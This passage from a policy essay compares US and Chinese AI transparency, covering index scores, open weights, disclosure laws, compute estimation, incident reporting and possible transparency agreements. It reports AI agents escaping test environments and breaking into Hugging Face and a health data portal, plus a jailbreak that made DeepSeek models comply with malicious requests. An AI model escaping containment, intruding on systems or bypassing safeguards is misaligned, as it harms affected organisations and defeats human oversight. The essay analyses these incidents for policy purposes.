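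For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of the 13 wrote reports on their own practices. For the other six, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Anthropic, the researchers gathered public information. They used AI agents to help with the search but checked everything the agents found.

| Company | Country | Are the scored model's weights open? | Score out of 100 |
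|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | United States | Yes | 95 |
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | United States | No | About 40 on average |
| DeepSeek | China | Yes | 32 |
| Meta | United States | Yes | 31 |
| Alibaba | China | Yes | 26 |
| xAI | United States | No | 14 |
| Midjourney | United States | No | 14 |

The average for all 13 companies was 41, down from 58 the year before, although part of the fall may reflect stricter criteria. Based on the published scores, the nine American companies averaged about 43 and the two Chinese ones about 29. Much of the difference comes from IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to other businesses and disclose far more than most of the industry. Without those two, the American average falls to about 31, barely above the Chinese one.

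The index therefore gives little support to the idea that the leading American AI companies are much more open than their Chinese rivals. However, it covers only two Chinese companies. Neither prepared its own report, and the researchers found that companies that did scored considerably higher. The scores are also getting old, because Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) assessed models such as DeepSeek-R1, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and OpenAI's o3, which newer models have since overtaken.

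The index also measures something slightly different from what a rival wants to know. Its focus is public accountability, so a company earns points for disclosing how much water it used in training or how it protects whistleblowers. Publishing a model's weights earns one point, the same as the water figure. For a foreign laboratory, the weights are worth far more than the water figure and probably more than most of the other items put together.

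Six companies earned no points in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) for basic information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. They included Amazon, Google, OpenAI and xAI, but not DeepSeek or Alibaba. The American companies' higher average came mostly from the items on use, such as how they measure a model's effects after release and who can hold them to account.

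Almost none of the companies disclosed their training compute. Stanford HAI also found that ten of the thirteen companies published none of the key figures on energy, carbon or water. Those ten included both Chinese companies as well as Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Energy figures would help outsiders estimate compute, so the leading companies in both countries were about equally closed about compute.

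### Models that anyone can test

Stanford HAI distinguishes between releasing a model's weights and being transparent as a company, which means explaining what the company does. DeepSeek and Alibaba had open-weight models but were not very transparent. Open weights still matter a great deal to a foreign government because they let it investigate a model without asking anyone.

In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published tests of three DeepSeek models, whose weights it had downloaded. When testers used a common trick for getting around a model's safeguards, the most secure of the three complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. The center has an interest in making American products look good, but anyone who doubts its DeepSeek results can download the same weights and repeat the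 tests.

Other foreign organisations have also learned from Chinese weights. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got out of a restricted test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute in August 2026. Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing models, used Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2 to analyse an intrusion into its systems because more tightly restricted American models had been less useful.

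Outsiders have much less freedom with the best American models. The British institute tests some of them, but only because the companies agree to it. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, so a Chinese researcher has to go through an intermediary to try their models. The researcher sees only the models' answers and cannot examine the weights or see how easily someone could remove the safeguards.

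Chinese officials have noticed the difference in openness. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure. The Straits Times adds that Chinese developers promote open weights partly because security teams can inspect such models and adapt them for defence. *AI development should be innovative, inclusive and cooperative, not zero-sum* (2026), an editorial in the state newspaper China Daily, says OpenAI and Anthropic use exclusive weights to build technical barriers and keep the gains of AI for a few firms.

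Liu's charge is therefore largely right about weights and model design. It is less convincing about safety practice, and one of his own colleagues gives the Americans some credit there. Li, in *中美AI博弈｜從斷鏈走向智能向善 為何需建立安全紅線？*, an article by the head of CICIR's institute for technology and cybersecurity, says that the United States has experience in releasing frontier models safely and in sharing information between government and companies. (Sharing with the American government does not make the information available to China, of course.)

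Open weights don't include the training data, give only rough clues to how much compute the developer used, and show nothing about the models it keeps private. A company decides which models to release and when, so open weights are a form of host-chosen disclosure. Once the weights are public, though, foreigners can test them however they like, and the company can't take them back.

### Have Chinese companies become more closed?

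Chinese companies withhold some of their work. In September 2025, Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest model, while continuing to release smaller ones. If other companies did the same, a foreign institute could still download many Chinese models but would learn less about the best ones.

By the autumn of 2026, Chinese developers had shown no clear sign of a general retreat from openness. Zhipu and Moonshot had both released important open-weight models that year. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, published in September, says that Chinese developers had increasingly promoted such models. The Transparency Index first scored Chinese companies in 2025, so there are no earlier scores to show whether they had become less open.

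### Safety tests and accidents

Several American companies publish a system card with each new model, describing how they tested it for dangerous abilities and what safeguards they added. Some also publish a safety framework, which sets out what they will do if a model reaches a certain level of danger. A Chinese analyst can learn from these documents which risks worry a company and roughly how capable it thinks its models are.

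Wan and colleagues found that companies gave limited detail about how they tested their models, often too little for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests, which matters because a model may score well on questions it has already seen. xAI published nothing about the risks of its model or what it had done to reduce them.

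The most detailed Chinese guidelines on AI risk come from the government. In September 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, oversaw a national AI safety framework that included the risk that AI might one day copy itself and seek power. An expanded version followed a year later. *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作* (Zheng, 2026), a commentary for the financial news outlet Yicai, describes a third version, which covers models that get round safeguards, deceive their testers or break out of isolation.

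Foreigners can learn a good deal from these frameworks about what Chinese regulators fear, but not how a particular Chinese model behaved when its developer tested it, which a good system card would show.

The difference is probably largest for accidents. Zheng was able to tell Chinese readers how OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face, including which weaknesses they used and what they reached. Much of that detail was public because both companies had published accounts of the break-in.

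American companies are not always the first to disclose their accidents. The Australian government, rather than OpenAI, announced that an OpenAI agent had broken into a public health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. OpenAI apologised on 28 September 2026 for the intrusion, which took place in June. But an accident is hard to hide for long when the victim is foreign, the press is free and the company wants to keep its customers' trust.

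Foreigners know about Kimi K3's escape because it happened in a British laboratory. If a similar escape took place inside a Chinese company, the company could report it only to regulators. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether Chinese developers have fewer accidents or publish fewer of them. China's leading companies may also run fewer risky experiments with agents, but outsiders have no good way to check that either.

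### Telling the public and telling the regulator

Both countries require AI companies to disclose information, but American state laws make more of it public. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies mainly to companies that train the largest models and have revenues above $500 million a year. They must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish how they manage severe risks.

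The states passed these laws out of concern for American consumers and citizens, not to inform China. In a June 2025 report on frontier AI commissioned by California's governor, Bommasani and colleagues argued that disclosure could improve accountability, competition and public trust. However, a document published for Californians is also available to anyone in Beijing.

California lets AI companies keep some information from the public. When a company publishes documents, it may leave out trade secrets and details that would endanger security, as long as it describes what kind of material it left out and why. It reports serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, usually within 15 days, and those reports are confidential. It also sends that office summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, which outsiders would otherwise know very little about.

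In China, a company that offers a chatbot or similar service to the public must usually pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration. It has to show regulators where its training data came from and how it filters forbidden content. Under technical rules issued in 2024, it should check at least 4,000 samples of its training data by hand, and at least 96 percent should be acceptable. It also needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Chinese regulators may therefore know more about a Chinese model's training data than any American authority knows about an American model's.

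A foreign analyst sees very little of this. The authorities publish lists of approved services, with each service's name, company and location, but not the assessments. An analyst can use the lists to see that a company is active and when it received approval, but not to judge how capable or safe a model is. The rules also do not apply to models that companies use only for research or internal work.

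| | California | China |
|---|---|---|
| What the public sees | Safety frameworks and reports on new frontier models | Names and basic details of approved services |
| What only officials see | Incident reports and summaries of internal risks | Security assessments, including information on training data |
| Main subject | Catastrophic risks | Forbidden content, privacy and other harms to users |

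The two countries' disclosure systems also cover different things, so a full exchange of documents would still leave gaps. An American analyst who read a Chinese filing on how well a chatbot avoids forbidden political topics would learn little about whether the chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon.

Neither country yet has a complete system for reporting accidents. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, told VOA that both would first need domestic rules requiring major companies to report serious incidents. California has such a rule, but the reports go to a state office, and the federal government would need a way to get them before it could warn Beijing.

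### Accounts and data centres

Publicly traded companies must disclose information they might prefer to withhold. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft publicly report their spending on buildings and equipment to American regulators every three months. OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies at the end of 2025 and had published far less about their finances.

Some Chinese AI companies have been more open about their finances than some American ones. Alibaba's shares trade in New York as well as Hong Kong, so it files accounts that Americans can read. Zhipu and MiniMax, two young AI companies, had to publish their revenue, losses and research spending before they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Foreigners could therefore study their audited accounts before OpenAI or Anthropic had published any. DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, has not had to publish such figures.

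Company accounts rarely show how much compute a particular data centre holds. Groups such as Epoch AI, a research institute, try to estimate it from satellite images, building permits and company announcements. Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a data centre needs cooling equipment to match its power use. Much of that equipment stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it.

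Suppose the cooling units at a site could handle 200 megawatts. If each chip, with its share of the other machinery, uses 2 kilowatts, the site can support about 100,000 chips. The estimate could be too high if the owner has not filled the building yet. Permits, delivery announcements and later images help narrow the estimate.

American data centres generate many public records, because developers need permission from local authorities, electricity companies plan new power lines, and neighbours object in public. Anyone can also hire an aeroplane to photograph the sites, as in the 1950s. In Memphis in 2025, environmental campaigners photographed xAI's data centre from the air and counted 35 gas turbines, although the company had applied for a permit for 15.

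Satellites can photograph Chinese buildings as clearly as American ones, but it is harder to find out what is inside the Chinese ones. Foreigners have less access to local documents, and nobody can hire a plane to take a closer look. Developers in both countries rent space from other firms, but in China there are fewer journalists and court cases to reveal who the tenant is. American export controls have also given Chinese companies a reason to hide where they got their chips.

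The type of chip matters as much as the size of the building. If the invented site were in China, and an analyst did not know whether it held advanced Nvidia chips or domestic ones that did a quarter as much work for the same electricity, the estimate of its computing power could be wrong by a factor of four. An outsider may therefore know where a Chinese data centre is and how much electricity it uses but have only a rough idea of how much computing it can do.

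### Military projects

Both governments keep the details of military AI secret, but the American press makes this harder for the United States. In September 2026 CNN reported that a chatbot had helped American intelligence analysts misidentify the cargo of a merchant ship. CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a programme on Chinese state television, reported that the system had mistaken the ship for one carrying nuclear material and that American forces had begun preparing to board it. It also quoted Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, on his published strategy to make the armed forces "AI-first".

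Chinese state television has good reason to dwell on American mistakes, but in this case it only had to repeat what an American network had already broadcast. No Chinese network could safely report a similar mistake by the Chinese armed forces. Foreign researchers have learned something about Chinese military AI from procurement notices and articles in military journals. They can use these sources to find out what the armed forces want to buy, but seldom whether a system works, and the authorities can withdraw them.

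The American and Chinese governments can disclose different amounts even about the same meeting. After President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump told reporters that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. His treasury secretary added that the two leaders wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions. According to jacquesthibs, China's record of the meeting was short and added few details. Officials' statements are not always accurate, so hearing more from American officials may not have made China much surer of American policy.

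### Are Chinese laboratories part of the state?

American officials and commentators often call Chinese laboratories "state-linked", a term that can mean several things. It fits the government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory well. Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua University, a public institution, and has taken money from state-backed funds. In January 2025 the United States restricted exports to Zhipu, saying it was helping to modernise the Chinese armed forces. Zhipu denied this claim. Alibaba has private shareholders around the world, and DeepSeek's money came from its founder's hedge fund.

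Private ownership gives a Chinese company limited protection from the government. A 2017 law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work, and a company that refused would have little chance of winning in court. The Chinese government can probably learn whatever it wants about DeepSeek, but it may not already know everything about the company or direct its research.

American laboratories also have government ties. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In the opinion article *How the US and China Can Step Back*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that the United States has since established a "de-facto licensing regime" for American models. American companies can still oppose their government in court and in the press, so their relationship with it differs from that of Chinese companies with theirs.

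A laboratory's ties to the state are a poor guide to how much it discloses. Zhipu has closer ties to the Chinese government than DeepSeek does, yet of the two, only Zhipu has published its financial accounts. Both have publicly released model weights that their American competitors would treat as their most valuable secrets.

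## What would each side learn from mutual AI transparency?

The United States and China are each open about some parts of AI and closed about others, so what each would learn from an agreement depends on what it covers. If both governments had to report accidents, the United States would probably learn more, because Chinese accidents seldom become public. China would learn far more if both had to hand over their best models, because anyone can already download many of China's leading models.

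The table compares six kinds of information that an agreement might disclose. It assumes that both governments report honestly and in equal detail.

| Information | What the United States knows about China now | What China knows about the United States now | Who would learn more | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Very little | A good deal | United States | Reassures |
| Safety tests | Official guidelines, few company reports | Long reports from some companies | United States, slightly | Reassures |
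| Capability results | Released models only | Released models only | Probably China | Reassures or alarms |
| Location and use of compute | Buildings, but often not the chips inside | Buildings and often their owners | United States | Exposes targets, though facts about use can reassure |
| Training methods | Often the details | General research | China | Helps copying |
| Weights | Many of the leading models | Few of the leading models | China | Helps copying |

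### Incidents

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test at a Chinese company and shuts down the computers of an American hospital. Investigators might trace the shutdown to China within hours without learning whether anyone had ordered it. A prompt explanation from the Chinese government could stop the American government from treating an accident as an attack. Both countries would gain, since neither wants a conflict over a faulty program.

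Governments would have to decide which incidents to report. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent accessing websites or other internet resources without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. Triolo's trigger would probably produce more reports and reveal more about each country's laboratories than Chan's, which would limit reporting to emergencies.

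Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. Reports are much more useful for accidents, because a government that had ordered an attack would say nothing or call it an accident. Beijing could make an honest explanation easier to believe by naming the company and sharing the agent's records. But those records might reveal an unfixed software flaw or show what an unreleased model can do. Triolo thinks an incident channel will last only if the two sides can protect sensitive information.

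The United States has more to learn from honest reports because it knows less about Chinese AI than China knows about American AI. China would still learn something, since American companies can keep quiet about accidents that harm nobody outside the company.

### Safety tests

Laboratories could exchange their test methods but not the results. For example, they could explain how they check whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, or whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test. Each country benefits if the other's tests improve, because a dangerous model can harm people in both countries. For a similar reason, the United States gave the Soviet Union its designs for locks on nuclear weapons.

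Copying is mostly harmless here, but sharing some details would be risky. A full list of the tricks that defeated a model's safeguards would help people misuse the model. A developer that knew the exact test questions could also train a model to pass without making it safer. The two sides could keep these details to themselves and still describe their procedures.

The United States would learn slightly more about procedures, since Chinese companies publish few safety reports. But Americans can already test Chinese open-weight models, so they would gain most from learning about models that Chinese companies have not released.

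### Capability results

American and Chinese companies usually publish test scores when they release a model. They say much less about models they use only internally, which may be considerably more capable. China would probably learn more than the United States from an exchange about these internal models, because American companies are generally thought to have the strongest ones.

The results could reassure a government or alarm it. It could relax a little if it learned that its rival's best internal model was no better than its public one. If it learned instead that the internal model could do months of AI research unaided, it might speed up its own programme, try to steal the model or make threats. The two governments would have to agree to disclose the results before either knew what they would be.

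Each side would also need a reason to believe the other's claims. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how countries could check such claims. The testers must know that they have the right model, since a laboratory could submit a weaker one. Both sides must also trust that the process will not leak their secrets, and the tests must measure what they are meant to measure. Scher and Thiergart warned that the science of testing was still at an early stage, so many important properties of a model might be impossible to verify even with the right model and a secure process.

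### The location and use of compute

American analysts can find large Chinese data centres but often cannot tell which chips are inside, so they would learn a lot from an honest count. The count could also seriously harm China, because the United States restricts sales of the best chips to China and a full list might reveal chips that Chinese companies obtained despite the rules. In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the restrictions again, including those on chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China has little reason to disclose its chip supplies to a government that is trying to limit them.

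A list of large data centres would also miss training runs divided among many smaller sites, and Scher and Thiergart expect developers to become better at dividing them. Twenty sites with 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips each could then do roughly the work of one site with 100,000. Each would use about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, which is too little to reveal the site. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking the chips themselves, starting from the few factories that can make them. Inspectors would then visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed.

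Inspection visits to data centres would help a saboteur more than an engineer, because they would show how a site gets its power and who guards it. Some data centres also run classified government networks, which would make inspection politically difficult in both countries.

Checking what the chips are doing is harder and would reveal more. One method is to repeat part of a company's computing in a data centre that both sides trust and see whether the results match what the company reported. This could show that the company was keeping to a limit on training, which would be much more reassuring than knowing the address of its data centre. But Scher and Thiergart think it could be "quite invasive", because the company would have to hand over some of its work. Engineers are trying to design checks that reveal less.

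### Training methods and weights

A full exchange of methods would give China much more new information than it would give the United States, because the leading American companies publish less about how they train their models. The United States might learn what data Chinese companies used and which experiments failed. Neither side would be much reassured, since neither could tell from a company's training methods what the company plans to do with the model.

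An exchange of weights would be even more unequal, although both sides would have the same duty. The United States would receive some models that Chinese companies had held back and many that it could already download. China would receive the most valuable property of several American companies. Chinese researchers could test the models thoroughly, but they could also remove the safeguards and use the models however they liked. The American government and the companies seem very unlikely to agree to this.

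### Why AI secrets differ from aerial photographs

A photograph taken under Open Skies could have shown where Soviet bombers stood and roughly how many there were, but American engineers would have learned very little from it about how to build a better bomber. The Soviet government had reason to fear that the United States would use the photographs to choose targets. An AI company that discloses a training method has to worry instead that its rival will use the method to build its own systems.

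After a bomber is photographed, its owner can move it or build a shelter for it. But a company can't make a rival forget a training method, which remains useful until someone finds a better one. Even if a country expels foreign inspectors, the inspectors' government keeps whatever they have learned.

Copying also creates a problem that Coe and Vaynman's model does not fully capture. In the model, inspection is dangerous because it raises what the monitor could gain from a conflict. A copied training method might do that by strengthening the monitor's armed forces, but it would also help the monitor's companies without a conflict. Even a fully credible promise not to attack would therefore not protect the country that disclosed the method.

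This difference applies mainly to methods and weights. A data centre's address or a plan of its power supply is much more like a photograph of an airfield.

### The argument that the United States would gain

The case for an American advantage has three premises:

1. The United States knows less about Chinese AI than China knows about American AI.
2. An agreement would bring both sides to about the same level of knowledge.
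3. The facts that the United States learned would be about as useful as the facts that China learned.

If all three premises are true, the United States gains more, like the open state in the example of the 100 facts. The first premise holds for accidents, chips and company safety tests but not for methods and weights, so the argument supports only some agreements. The third premise also depends on the subject, because one training method could be worth more than a hundred accident reports.

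Even where the United States does know less, a serious objection to the second premise is that reports each government wrote about itself would not bring the two sides to the same level of knowledge. Americans would have trouble checking the number of accidents the Chinese government reported, while a newspaper would be more likely to discover an accident that an American official left out. The United States might then reveal more than it learned, much as General Twining feared when he returned from Moscow.

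A supporter of the argument could reply that even a few Chinese reports would be an improvement. Foreign testers could also catch some omissions by studying Chinese open-weight models. These are good reasons to think the United States would gain something from exchanging reports, but they do not show that it would gain more than China.

### The argument that China would gain

The opposite case has four premises:

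1. American companies have better models and methods than Chinese companies.
2. Chinese companies could copy them if they learned enough about them.
3. An agreement would reveal enough.
4. American companies would find less to copy in China.

Many American officials accept the first premise. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a panel discussion reported by VOA that the United States had an advantage but China was close enough to believe it could catch up. The second is also plausible because Chinese companies have excellent engineers, although a shortage of advanced chips would limit their use of some methods.

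The fourth premise is not obvious. American companies do use Chinese work. In March 2026 Cursor, an American maker of programming tools, acknowledged that it had built a model on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. A country with more chips can also gain more from a good method. If the United States had 80 chips and China had 10, a method that doubled the work each chip did would be worth 80 extra chips to the United States and 10 to China.

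If China alone learned such a method, the American lead in computing would fall from 8:1 to 4:1. If each side learned an equally good method from the other, the lead would stay at 8:1. But Chinese companies already publish many of their methods, so an agreement would mostly give the United States methods it could have read about anyway. The fourth premise is therefore right about what an agreement would add, even if Chinese methods are valuable.

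The third premise is the weakest. Governments can warn each other about accidents, or describe how they test for dangerous abilities, without revealing how anyone trained a model. Even inspections need not expose a company's most valuable secrets, as the chemical weapons treaty shows. The argument is much stronger against an agreement that lets foreign inspectors examine a company's code. Supporters of such an agreement could fairly reply that a strict limit on training might be impossible to verify without some access to the code.

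### Copying without an agreement

American companies say that Chinese rivals already copy their models through distillation. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. It does not need the stronger model's weights or code.

Companies often use distillation on their own models. In January 2025 DeepSeek published smaller models made by training Alibaba and Meta models on about 800,000 examples prepared with its R1 model. This training made them much better at mathematics and programming. The dispute is about Chinese companies distilling American models without permission.

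In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In a White House memo that spring, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

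The Chinese government called the accusations groundless and said it protects intellectual property. DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the charge in September 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on R1. DeepSeek's researchers said R1 had not learned by copying examples of reasoning from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web pages they had used for training contained some AI-written text.

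Outsiders cannot easily check Anthropic's claim, because only Anthropic can see its account records. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused and has campaigned for tighter chip controls. But its claim was fairly specific, attributing more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. The MiniMax figure is about sixteen times the number of examples DeepSeek used for its smaller models, so copying on that scale could have made a real difference. The DeepSeek figure is much weaker evidence of a benefit. Neither figure measures how much the copying improved the Chinese models.

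If the accusations are broadly true, they support the view that Chinese companies want to copy American models and can. They also suggest that refusing an agreement would not prevent this, just as the Soviet Union's refusal of Open Skies did not keep American cameras out of its airspace. An accident report would add very little to what a company could learn from millions of the models' answers.

Distillation reproduces what a model does without revealing how its developer made it. A Chinese company that relied on distillation would have to wait for each new American model before copying it. If an agreement revealed the training method, the company could improve on it and perhaps move ahead. The possibility of distillation is therefore a poor reason to treat training methods as already public.

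If the Chinese denials are true, Chinese companies have nearly caught up with American ones largely through their own work. They might then gain less from learning American methods than the second argument assumes.

### When China does most of the monitoring

Scher and Thiergart imagine a future in which China would inspect much more than the United States would. An American company, working with the US government, builds an AI system that can do almost any job a person could do remotely. The United States has about 80 percent of the world's AI chips, and no other country has stolen the system. China fears that Americans will use it to create far more capable systems very quickly, and threatens war if they continue.

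To avoid a war that could become nuclear, the United States and China agree that China may check that American AI is advancing slowly. The United States has much less to monitor because China has few chips. China might also receive older American models or a share of the economic benefits.

Scher and Thiergart offer this as a plausible story, not a forecast. They set it in early 2026, which passed without such a system or threat. The 80 percent figure is also part of the story, though it is not far from some real estimates. Epoch AI calculated in 2025 that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers Epoch had identified, and China about 15 percent. Its list covered only a small part of the world's total.

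An agreement could produce a similar imbalance without giving China any special rights. Suppose the United States had 8 million AI chips and China had 1 million, and the rules allowed one inspection a year for every 100,000 chips. American sites would receive 80 inspections and Chinese sites 10. The INF Treaty worked similarly, but the Soviet Union had more missiles and so received more inspections.

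Chinese inspectors would learn a great deal from visiting the companies with the most to copy. The United States would accept this only if the alternative was much worse. Scher and Thiergart point out that it might not need an agreement if it could keep its lead through export controls and protect its models from theft. In the story, however, there is a threat of war, and both countries gain if the agreement prevents it, even though China learns far more from the inspections.

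The United States would probably still want to inspect China more closely than China's number of chips alone would justify. If an agreement held American developers to a slow pace, a secret Chinese project would need fewer chips to catch up than it would in an open race. China could spread those chips among small sites, which are the hardest to find. The longer the American slowdown lasted, the more the United States would need to know about such sites.

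### What the two governments have agreed

The agreements that the United States and China have announced are far more modest. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said that month that he did not think such talks would happen if China were leading, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

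Chinese and US officials held a first round of AI talks in September, alongside trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive", which reveals little about what either side disclosed.

President Xi then visited Washington, and on 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a separate channel for incidents. China confirmed both the next day but called the subject AI, while Trump prefers "Super Intelligence". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which otherwise use almost the same words. The two sides would "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next meeting due by November.

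Neither statement explained how the channel would work. The Greek technology outlet InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the White House had not said which incidents would justify using it, what information each side would share, or when it would open. Earlier talks had considered notices about incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to the Hungarian outlet Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026). That threshold would exclude most of the accidents a foreign laboratory could learn from.

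Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Bessent also suggested discussing AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. Both countries could discuss these dangers without revealing much about their own models. A terrorist group with a biological weapon would threaten China as well as the United States, so the possible joint gain is large.

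Bessent went a little further in a speech in New York on 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This was the clearest sign that the dialogue might cover safety tests. But best practices are methods, and Bessent did not promise that either country would share a particular model's test results. He also warned his audience to have no illusions about the differences between the two countries.

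Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. It is unclear whether officials held the promised dialogue session there or, if they did, what they exchanged. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what Trump's "joint guardrails" would contain or when the two countries would negotiate them.

The most specific result was the understanding on human involvement in major military decisions, but the written statements released after the meeting left it out, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The state news agency Xinhua, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported more generally that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control.

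A promise about human control differs from transparency because it doesn't require either side to show the other anything. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The governments would first have to decide which operations count as major and how much a human must do. An officer who approves every AI recommendation within two seconds is involved in the decision but may not be exercising the control the two presidents intended. A foreign inspector would find it very hard to tell that officer from one who thought carefully about each case.

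Of the six kinds of information in the table, incident reports are the only kind the governments have clearly agreed to share, and they have not published a threshold for reporting. They may also exchange test methods if the dialogue develops as Bessent expected. The announced terms do not mention capability results, chips, training methods or weights. Trump has said that he does not want to share the American lead in AI with China, which makes sharing training methods or weights especially unlikely.

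The two governments have therefore started with subjects on which American companies risk little and the United States knows less than China does. In principle this favours the United States, but the announced terms include no inspections, so each government would decide for itself what to report. The United States will learn more than it does now only if Beijing chooses to report accidents it could keep secret.

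## Does it matter more who is open or who is ahead?

In 1955 the Soviet Union was more closed than the United States and weaker in most weapons. Either difference could explain why it refused inspection. Separating the two explanations requires looking at countries that were closed but strong, or open but weak.

### Four combinations

A country's openness affects how much a rival learns from an agreement, while whether the country is ahead or behind affects what the rival can do with the information. A country can lead in one field and trail in another, so the table describes its position in one particular field.

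| Position | What it would like to see | What it would like to hide | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open and ahead | The rival's hidden forces and projects | The few secrets behind its lead | American air power in 1955 |
| Open and behind | The rival's better technology | Particular weaknesses | British war stocks in 1932 |
| Closed and ahead | Whether the rival is catching up | How it got ahead | American AI training methods |
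| Closed and behind | The rival's better technology | Numbers, locations and weaknesses | Soviet bombers in 1955 |

The Soviet Union's secrecy, or its leaders' habits, must have contributed to its refusals of inspection, because weakness alone does not explain them. By 1972 it had roughly as many long-range missiles as the United States, but it kept refusing foreign inspectors at its military sites until the mid-1980s.

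Openness did not make countries welcome inspectors either. Britain had a free press and still wanted to hide its empty stores. The United States was both open and ahead in biotechnology when it rejected inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001.

Being ahead can make transparency more or less attractive, depending on whether a rival would use what it learns to choose targets or to copy. Targeting is a greater threat to the weaker side, so the Soviet Union worried about inspection where it was behind. The United States worried about it where it was ahead, because the stronger side has more to fear from being copied.

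### Why Chinese strategists say transparency favours the strong

Chinese nuclear strategists have made the argument about targets more openly than Soviet officials did. In *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking*, a Carnegie collection of essays by Chinese experts, the arms control scholar Wu Riqiang says many of his colleagues believe that strong countries can use demands for transparency to pressure weak ones, and that a weak country that complies exposes its weaknesses. He quotes Teng Jianqun, who writes that strong and weak countries "cannot possibly be lined up and measured according to the same standard".

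An invented example shows why the size of a nuclear force matters. Suppose a country has 20 missiles, and a rival that knows where they are has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one. The rival then has about a 36 percent chance of destroying them all and escaping retaliation. If it has failed to find two of them, it has no chance. A country with 400 missiles could publish every location, and the rival's chance of destroying them all would still be practically zero.

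Wu makes the same comparison with real forces. The United States and Russia have told each other how many nuclear weapons they have and the coordinates of their bases, because each has enough to survive an attack. Britain and France have small forces but keep a quiet submarine hidden at sea, so they can safely publish the number of their missiles. Writing in the mid-2010s, Wu thought China had no more than about 300 nuclear weapons and could not build quiet submarines. Secrecy kept its rivals unsure whether they could prevent it from retaliating.

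This is an argument for hiding some facts and not others. Wu thinks that knowing the exact number of weapons, where they are stored, and the range and accuracy of the missiles would help an attacker. He thinks China could safely give the rough size of its force, and that announcing missile tests would strengthen deterrence by showing what China could do. Li Bin, another Chinese expert, expects that as the weapons become harder to destroy, China will be able to rely on hiding their locations and no longer need to hide their number.

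Wu also admits that some of China's secrecy comes from a closed political culture and from habit rather than from weakness. For example, the address of the missile force's headquarters was secret even though foreign leaders had visited the building.

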